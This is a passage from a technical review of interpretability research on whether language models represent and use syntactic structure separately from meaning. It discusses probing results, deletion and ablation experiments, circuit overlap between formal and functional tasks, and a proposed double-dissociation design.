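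*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, based on four tasks. For every task, the most informative layers were earlier in the multilingual model, so layer numbers from one model may not apply to another. A closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging also cast doubt on how neatly ordered the pipeline is.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not firmly support a separation by layers. Their probe also accounts for each token's position, and they compared results across training rounds and random starting points. They found stronger regularities this way than from layer depth alone.

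Meaning may also account for less of the upper layers' representations than the pipeline suggests. In *The Universe of Utterances*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) used the directions in which BERT's sentence vectors vary most to look for the sentences that produce particular patterns in those vectors. Even in the higher layers, these patterns mostly reflected a mixture of low-level features, many related to sentence complexity. A probe could still find meaning there, because a property can be easy to detect even if it accounts for little of the variation.

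Newer models show a different pattern for simpler properties. In 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes can read inflection, such as number and tense, at every layer. A word's dictionary form is easiest to read in the early layers and gets harder with depth. Inflection probes score far above controls with random labels, but dictionary-form probes score barely above their own controls, perhaps because there are thousands of dictionary forms and many are rare.

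These results cover only part of the pipeline. Inflection marks a word's grammatical form but does not show which other words it depends on. The dictionary form of "bank" is the same for a river bank and a money bank, so the decline with depth shows that words become harder to identify, not necessarily that their meanings are lost.

### Which kind of meaning?

The tasks at the end of the classical pipeline, semantic roles and coreference, test neither word meaning nor the sentence meaning that paraphrases share. Studies of these two kinds of meaning seem to disagree. In BERT-large, the orthogonal probe worked best at layer 6 for WordNet categories and at layer 16 for syntax, so word meaning peaked earlier than structure. In DeepSeek-V3, sentence meaning was strongest in the middle layers, while structure was present throughout.

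Distinguishing the two kinds of meaning largely resolves the contradiction. The WordNet test gives a word the same category in every sentence, so recognising the word is enough to answer correctly, and words are easy to identify in the early layers. A paraphrase can use different words in a different order, so a model has to combine the meanings of several words before it can represent the paraphrase like the original.

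Word sense is also a kind of lexical meaning, but it depends on the rest of the sentence. In BERT-base, it became easier to decode all the way to the last layer.

The tests of structure differ in the same way. The DeepSeek-V3 study compares part-of-speech sequences. Many words have only one common part of speech, so even the early layers can contain most of this information. Recovering a dependency tree requires more context.

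| Property | How far the word alone determines it | Where it is easiest to read |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet category | Almost completely | Layer 6 of 24 in BERT-large |
| Part-of-speech sequence | Mostly | High at every layer in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Word sense | Only in part | Last of 12 layers in BERT-base |
| Dependency tree | Only in part | Layer 16 of 24 in BERT-large |
| Sentence meaning | Very little | Middle layers of DeepSeek-V3 |

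The need for context seems to explain why these properties appear in different layers better than the division between meaning and structure does. One kind of meaning and one kind of structure are available in early layers, and other kinds of both appear later. Grammatical roles in BERT also fit this account, since vectors from early layers mostly reflect the role a noun usually has, and those from later layers mostly reflect its role in the sentence.

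The account doesn't explain why word sense, dependency trees and sentence meaning peak at quite different depths even though all three need context. The models also differ in size and in whether they use following words, and some tests use word vectors while others use sentence vectors. Testing all five properties in one model, with the same kind of probe where possible, would show how much of the pattern comes from these differences in models and tests.

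### Different peaks and separate encoding

Even in a single model, probes for meaning and structure can peak at different layers without the two being encoded separately. Suppose a syntax probe scores 80%, 84% and 83% at three successive layers, and a meaning probe scores 70%, 72% and 73%. The syntax probe peaks at the second layer and the meaning probe at the third, but all three layers contain information about both.

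Stronger evidence of separation would be one layer where structure is easy to decode and meaning is close to its control score, and another where the reverse is true. The early layers of DeepSeek-V3 come closest to the first pattern, because similarity there is high between sentences with the same structure and low between paraphrases. But the middle layers contain a good deal of both structure and meaning.

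Meaning and structure also do not need to be in different layers to have separate directions, since the orthogonal probe found separate dimensions for WordNet categories and syntax within single layers of BERT-large.

A pipeline, in which later layers compute meaning from structure in a middle layer, would be evidence against independence, because damaging the structure would also damage the meaning. Probe scores can't show whether a model works this way, because two unrelated computations may also finish at different depths.

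### The same probe for nouns and syntax trees

Meaning and structure are hard to compare partly because studies use different methods for each. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the structural probe for both. The probe's distances have to match the number of links between two words in a dependency tree for syntax, and between two nouns in WordNet for word meaning.

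They used only nouns so that the probe could not score well just by telling parts of speech apart. The nouns came from a list of 35,352 sets of words, and the dependency trees came from English web text. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted distances at the best layer. Each probe had 200 dimensions.

| Model | Nouns in WordNet | Dependency trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0, trained on English speech | 0.10 | 0.76 |
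| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.82 |

In Hewitt and Manning's syntax test on news text, simply linking every word to its neighbour gave a correlation of 0.58. The noun probe has no such shortcut in text and must place thousands of words in a single hierarchy. The two probes' scores therefore don't show that Llama 2 represents syntax twice as well as word meaning.

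The orthogonal probe's correlation for WordNet was about 0.8 in the much smaller BERT-large, which also suggests that results depend heavily on how a probe is tested. That probe compared words within ordinary sentences, and many common words probably occurred in both its training and test data. Orhan and colleagues tested their probe only on nouns held back from training.

Comparing models on the same test is more informative. From Pythia to Llama 2, the syntax score rose by only 0.01, while the noun score rose by 0.12. Syntax scores levelled off at small model sizes. Noun scores rose steadily with size among the Pythia models and levelled off only at about 7 billion parameters, in Llama 2. This may be because a model has far more nouns to learn than types of grammatical link. But Llama 2 was also trained on different data, so size may not be the only cause.

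Noun scores were highest at intermediate layers in all the models, which qualifies the idea that a word's category is available as soon as the model identifies the word. Models often split long or rare words into several tokens, and Orhan and colleagues think the models need several layers to combine these tokens and place the whole word in the hierarchy.

The researchers did not compare the noun and syntax subspaces, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two overlap.

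### The order of learning

Orhan and colleagues also applied the probes to a small speech model at many points during its training. Distances between speech sounds appeared first, then a partial hierarchy of nouns, and then syntax. Each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before.

The position of nouns in this sequence is uncertain because the researchers compared the curves after rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1. A noun score that levelled off early at 0.10 would count as fully developed, even though the model had learned little of the hierarchy.

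Sound may also account for most of that score. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet, but they also sound alike because they share a word. Speech models trained on French, music or environmental sounds had noun scores in the same range as models trained on English. But the English models grouped most WordNet categories better, so they had probably learned something about meaning. This isn't enough evidence to determine when a full hierarchy would emerge.

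A similar problem affects the syntax result, but less severely. Models without English training also reached fairly high syntax scores, mostly because they placed neighbouring words close together. But in the models trained on English, the distances between words matched the correct trees better than they matched a simple chain linking each word to the next. Orhan and colleagues leave open whether syntax or word meaning comes first.

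The training task may also affect the order. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and tracked nine kinds of information, from acoustic features to dependency structure. These had different layer profiles and learning curves, partly because some are further removed from the sound or require the model to combine information over a longer stretch of speech.

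During training, some models learned to predict labels based on acoustic features, while others learned to predict more abstract labels, which the researchers derived from the hidden layers of an earlier model. The more abstract labels made the different kinds of information develop more in parallel. De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the training task also strongly affected the layer profiles. If this also holds for text models, the order comes partly from what a model has to predict and only partly from language itself.

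In text models, the timing again depends on the kind of meaning. Information about individual words is available early in training, while the model may learn to represent the meaning of whole sentences later. In Pythia and OLMo-2, the dictionary forms of words are easiest to read early in training and then slowly become harder, while inflection stays easy. The centroid study of Pythia found a large syntax component early in training and a sentence-meaning component that grew later.

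In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) examined whether two properties use the same directions as they develop, which learning curves do not show. They trained probes for nine tasks, covering syntax, meaning and reasoning, at successive stages of five BERT training runs, and compared both the probes' scores and the subspaces the probes used.

The models acquired syntax quickly, after about 0.5% of training. They continued to improve later on tasks that depend on meaning and reasoning, because they got better at using distant context. The subspaces for different tasks emerged and shared information during an early phase of rapid learning, then became more specialised. Linguistically related tasks shared information throughout training, but most during the early phase.

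Separate subspaces in a finished model may therefore have overlapped more earlier in training. This makes it less likely that a model keeps meaning and structure apart from the start. Related tasks still partly share subspaces, which suggests that specialisation is a matter of degree.

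## Does the model use them separately when it predicts words?

A language model can compute a property and then not use it. Each step uses only certain weighted sums of a vector's numbers. A property may remain in the vector because nothing has overwritten it, because it is correlated with something the model needs, or because an earlier layer has already used it. A probe can find the property in all three cases.

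To test whether a model uses information it carries, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure its predictions. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a simple case in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*. Researchers hide the verb "is" in "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping" and have the model predict the missing word. They then move the vector for "cat" towards the plural, along the direction that separates singular from plural nouns, and let the model finish its calculation. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", it was using that direction to choose the verb.

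A result like this shows that a model uses grammatical number. To show that it uses structure separately from meaning, researchers would also have to check that the same change does not affect choices based on meaning.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If models relied on the structure that probes find, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntax probes on each model: a structural probe, its orthogonal version, and one that picks each word's head. They also tested the models on BLiMP, where a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

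Differences in the structural probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relation was not statistically significant. The head probe's score explained none of the variation. Among 13 areas of grammar, only the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to showed a significant relation. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to predict how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe predicted performance on irregular word forms, although GloVe contains no syntax trees.

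An average over all the links in a sentence could hide the one link that matters, so Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult BLiMP tests and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the tests, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40% to 60% of cases. Agreement would be similar if their successes were unrelated. For example, a probe that is right 70% of the time and an independent model that is right 60% of the time would match in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases.

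This does not show that the models ignore the structure. The probes make errors, especially on distant words, and a model may fail a BLiMP pair for other reasons, such as not knowing an irregular plural. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene in the models. Even a strong correlation would not have proved that the models use the structure, since a better model may do better on both the probes and BLiMP.

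### Deleting a property before the prediction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted linguistic properties from BERT-base's vectors and counted how many words it still predicted correctly. Deleting the directions that a single probe uses isn't enough. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second is a noisy copy of the first. A probe will rely mainly on the first number, but once that is gone, a new probe can use the second. The method, called iterative nullspace projection, therefore works in rounds:

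1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that nothing remains along the directions the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until it does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.

The centroid removal in DeepSeek-V3 did not include the retraining in step 3, and Acevedo and colleagues measured its effects only on vectors, not on the model's predictions.

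Deleting many directions harms a model whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for BERT's last layer on predicting a hidden word from its context. With intact vectors, BERT got about 57% of the words right.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
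|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical relation | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The first row is not evidence about grammatical relations, because the deletion left nothing to predict from. It covered 820 directions (20 rounds with 41 labels each), but BERT-base's vectors have only 768 numbers. In a second version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. Deleting relation types then lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 12.3%. But when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct relation types again and retrained the output layer, accuracy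 rose only to 73.8%, so the deletion had evidently removed much more than the relation types.

The evidence is better for the 12 parts of speech. Deleting the directions that encode them lowered the score by over 20 points more than deleting random directions did, and supplying the correct tags fully restored it. BERT therefore uses information about word category, or something closely correlated with it, when it predicts words.

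How easily a probe detects a property is a poor guide to how much the property affects word prediction. A probe for the start of a phrase beat guessing the most common label by 26 points, but deleting this information lowered prediction accuracy by only 0.6 points more than the random control did. For named entities, the probe's lead was less than 5 points, but the extra drop in accuracy was 8.5 points. In the test with visible words, Elazar and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion. This is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.77 would not have been significant.

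BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer need them in the last one. Elazar and colleagues deleted information about these boundaries from an earlier layer and let the remaining layers run. Predictions of hidden words worsened most when they deleted phrase starts at layer 5 or 7, or phrase ends at layer 6.

The experiments did not measure effects on meaning separately. The share of correctly predicted words depends on both grammar and meaning, and named entities are the only property in the table that is close to meaning. However, deleting the 12 parts of speech may have harmed grammar more than meaning. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example predicting "rotate" instead of "and".

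Choosing the right noun depends heavily on meaning, so a lot of the information about meaning probably survived. There is no reverse experiment that deletes word meaning and checks whether BERT still predicts conjunctions and determiners.

### Three dimensions for agreement

Deleting hundreds of directions makes it hard to know what other information was removed. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, instead looked for the smallest subspace that contains a property. They trained a projection together with a small neural network that predicts the property from the projected representation, and increased the number of dimensions until accuracy was within five percentage points of the best they could reach.

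In layer 8 of BERT-base, seven dimensions were enough to predict 45 parts of speech with 88% accuracy. A probe needed 256 dimensions to reach 75% on random tags, which it can only memorise. Predicting the type of a grammatical relation took five or six dimensions in the layers tested, and predicting which words are linked took 13 to 20.

To test what BERT uses when it predicts words, they found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes verb forms and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of noun, such as singular and plural. They then projected one or the other out of BERT's last-layer vectors, which removed less than 1% of the dimensions. The test sentences resembled "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the noun nearest the main verb differs in number from the subject. BERT had to predict either the hidden subject or the hidden main verb.

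Removing the verb subspace made BERT's choice between "is" and "are" much less certain, but had little effect on its choice between "author" and "authors". Removing the noun subspace mainly affected the choice between "author" and "authors" instead. BERT could still largely predict the right part of speech for each gap. The total probability of all verbs in the verb's position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace, and the total for nouns in the subject's position fell from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun subspace.

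This is strong evidence of selective use, because each removal serves as a control for the other. But both outcomes concern grammar. Hernandez and Andreas could have used the same predictions to test whether BERT still preferred "author" to a noun that makes no sense in the sentence, but they did not. Singular and plural also differ in meaning, since "authors" refers to more than one person.

Another limit is that the experiment changes the vector for the gap after BERT's last layer, when only the output step remains. By then, the vector already reflects what BERT has computed about the subject. Removing three dimensions there shows which directions BERT uses to output the verb form, but not how earlier layers identified the subject.

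### Neurons and attention heads

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual components that grammar depends on in seven larger models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, the researchers found the 1% of units across all layers that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a unit is a single number in a layer's vector. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same type by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The average drop for each model ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model to 20.9 in Gemma 3.

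Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked for units that respond to changes in meaning, by replacing nouns or verbs with others that kept the sentence grammatical. About 13% of these units were also agreement units. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

However, agreement shared only about 6% to 8% of its units with other kinds of grammatical contrast, less than it shared with changes of words. On this measure, the units for agreement are not part of a general system for syntax that is separate from meaning. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether disabling the agreement units also harmed predictions that depend on meaning. They also acknowledge that looking at single units could miss subspaces spread over many units.

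An experiment on attention heads did measure an outcome that depends on meaning. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in the small version of GPT-2 that usually draw information from a verb's subject. They forced these heads to draw only on "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should have given "made" a higher probability than "blooming" as the next word, as if the bed were the subject.

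They scored the preference on a scale from 0, the model's preference when "bed" is the only noun, to 1, its preference when "flower" is. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model's predictions still mostly fit "flower" as the subject. Four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, too often to conclude that the syntax heads are special. The difference was clearer on a measure based on all possible next words, where random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations.

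Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may have the same information elsewhere. Any ablation study can face this problem. If a model stores structure in two places, deleting one may change nothing even though the model uses both. A small effect on grammar or meaning is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the deleted component.

### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that can perform a task almost by themselves. The components are attention heads and MLPs. MLPs are blocks that process each word's vector separately.

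The distinction they tested comes from Mahowald and colleagues. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, and functional competence is the ability to use language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. In the human brain, some neuroscientists argue, the two depend on different regions. Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks of each kind:

| Group | Task | Example, with the expected answer in brackets |
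|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet [are] |
| | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that [she] |
| | Words like "ever" that need a negative context | The customer that the managers liked has [never] |
| | Word categories | Roses are a type of [flower] |
| | Plurals of invented words | There was one trult. Now there are two [trults] |
| Functional | Identifying a recipient | Alice and Bob met. Alice gave a book to [Bob] |
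| | Tracking objects | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the [apple] |
| | Recalling an object's colour | I see a red puzzle. What color is it? [red] |
| | Comparing years | The war lasted from 1842 to 18[43 or later] |
| | Capitals | France, whose capital, [Paris] |

To find a circuit, they paired each sentence with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They estimated how much the prediction would change if one connection carried the signal from the corrupted sentence instead. They then kept the connections with the largest effects and fed corrupted signals through all the others. If m is the full model's score, m₀ its score on corrupted sentences and m_C the circuit's score, the circuit's faithfulness is

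(m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

With scores of 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, this is (0.6 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 87%. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85%. Across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average circuit for each task contained between 0.7% and 3% of all connections.

They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20 / 180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for one of each. These values are well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2% of the connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. But formal tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional tasks, which is evidence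 against a single region for formal competence.

A second measure gave the distinction more support. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. Across the two groups, the medians were only 1% and 5%. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. In the journal version (2026), they take this as a sign that formal tasks share some mechanisms, even if not every formal task needs all of them.

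The two measures can disagree because overlap counts all connections equally, whereas performance depends most on the important ones. Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. The agreement circuit contained 0.7% of the connections and the colour circuit 3%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger.

### Formal and functional are not syntax and meaning

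Mahowald and colleagues count the meaning of individual words as formal competence, along with syntax and word forms. Knowing that roses are a type of flower is therefore formal competence, as subject-verb agreement is, although WordNet probes use this kind of relation to test word meaning. The functional tasks also depend on meaning, but they require arithmetic, factual knowledge or memory for a situation as well. A model could therefore have completely separate circuits for formal and functional tasks without separating syntax from word meaning at all.

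Researchers also define "formal" and "functional" differently. Rocchetti and Ferrara list semantics, including the choice of a word's sense, under functional phenomena. So results about "functional" abilities in one paper may concern properties that another paper calls formal.

The comparison more relevant to meaning and structure is within the formal group, between word categories and the grammatical tasks. The circuit for word categories overlapped more in its connections with the circuits for recipients, objects and colours than with those for agreement, negative contexts and invented plurals, though its large size may partly explain this. But when the circuits were compared by performance, it grouped with the grammatical tasks. A single task also cannot represent word meaning as a whole.

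### Changing structure alone and meaning alone

For neuroscientists, the strongest evidence that two functions are separate is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only the first function and damage to another region impairs only the second. Saha and colleagues applied this standard only to small recurrent networks, and they name measuring behaviour as the next step for language models.

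A decisive experiment would need two interventions and two outcomes. One prediction can supply both outcomes. For example, the invented opening "The dog behind the cats" could be followed by "sleeps", "sleep", "rusts" or "rust". The measure of structure is the combined probability of the singular verbs, "sleeps" and "rusts", and the measure of meaning is the combined probability of the verbs that suit an animal, "sleeps" and "sleep".

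The structural intervention would change the vectors so that "cats" becomes the subject. The intervention on meaning would replace the animal content of both nouns with that of vehicles and keep their number and position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related technique, which replaces a subject or object inside the encoding of a sentence with a fixed form. If the model uses the two properties separately, it should prefer these verbs:

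| Intervention | Preferred verb |
|---|---|
| None | sleeps |
| Make "cats" the subject | sleep |
| Turn the animals into vehicles | rusts |
| Both changes | rust |
| Random change of the same size | sleeps |

Suppose the structural change lowered the preference for a singular verb from 90% to 15% but left the preference for an animal verb at 95%. The change would be selective. If the second preference also fell to 60%, the change would have damaged meaning too. If changing structure disturbed the choice by meaning but not the reverse, the result would match the asymmetry that Acevedo and colleagues reported in vectors.

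Changing a property is more informative than deleting it. Almost any serious damage will push a model's accuracy in choosing between two verbs towards 50%, but only a change to the right information should reliably reverse its choice. The steering experiment on Llama 3 pushed answers in both directions along a semantic relation but did not measure grammar.

A double dissociation can have little to do with meaning if neither outcome isolates it. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that changing the length of vectors lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4%, while changing their angle lowered it by only 1.6%. Changing the angle harmed the model's overall predictions far more than changing the length did. But those predictions include grammatical words as well as content words, so they do not isolate meaning.

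*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the required design. It compares ordinary grammar with artificial rules based on word order, and disables the 1% of neurons most important for each, with random neurons as a control. Disabling the neurons for one kind of grammar harmed that kind more than disabling the neurons for the other did, consistently in English and Italian but only sometimes in Japanese. The same method would work for agreement and word meaning.

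Researchers would also need to test the interventions on sentences unlike those used to find them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out that methods that learn where to intervene can overfit. A direction learned only from sentences about dogs and cats might encode those animals rather than the role of subject. Repeating the changes at several layers, and in several places at once, would reduce the risk of missing an effect because the model has a second copy of the information.

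The choice of nouns matters most. In "The dog behind the cars", an intervention that makes "cars" the subject should change both the verb's number and its meaning, from "sleeps" to "rust". A model that made this change would be using structure correctly to work out what the sentence is about, so the result could not show whether the intervention had also altered the meaning of the words. If the nouns are two animals, one singular and one plural, changing the subject should not make a verb like "rust" more likely.
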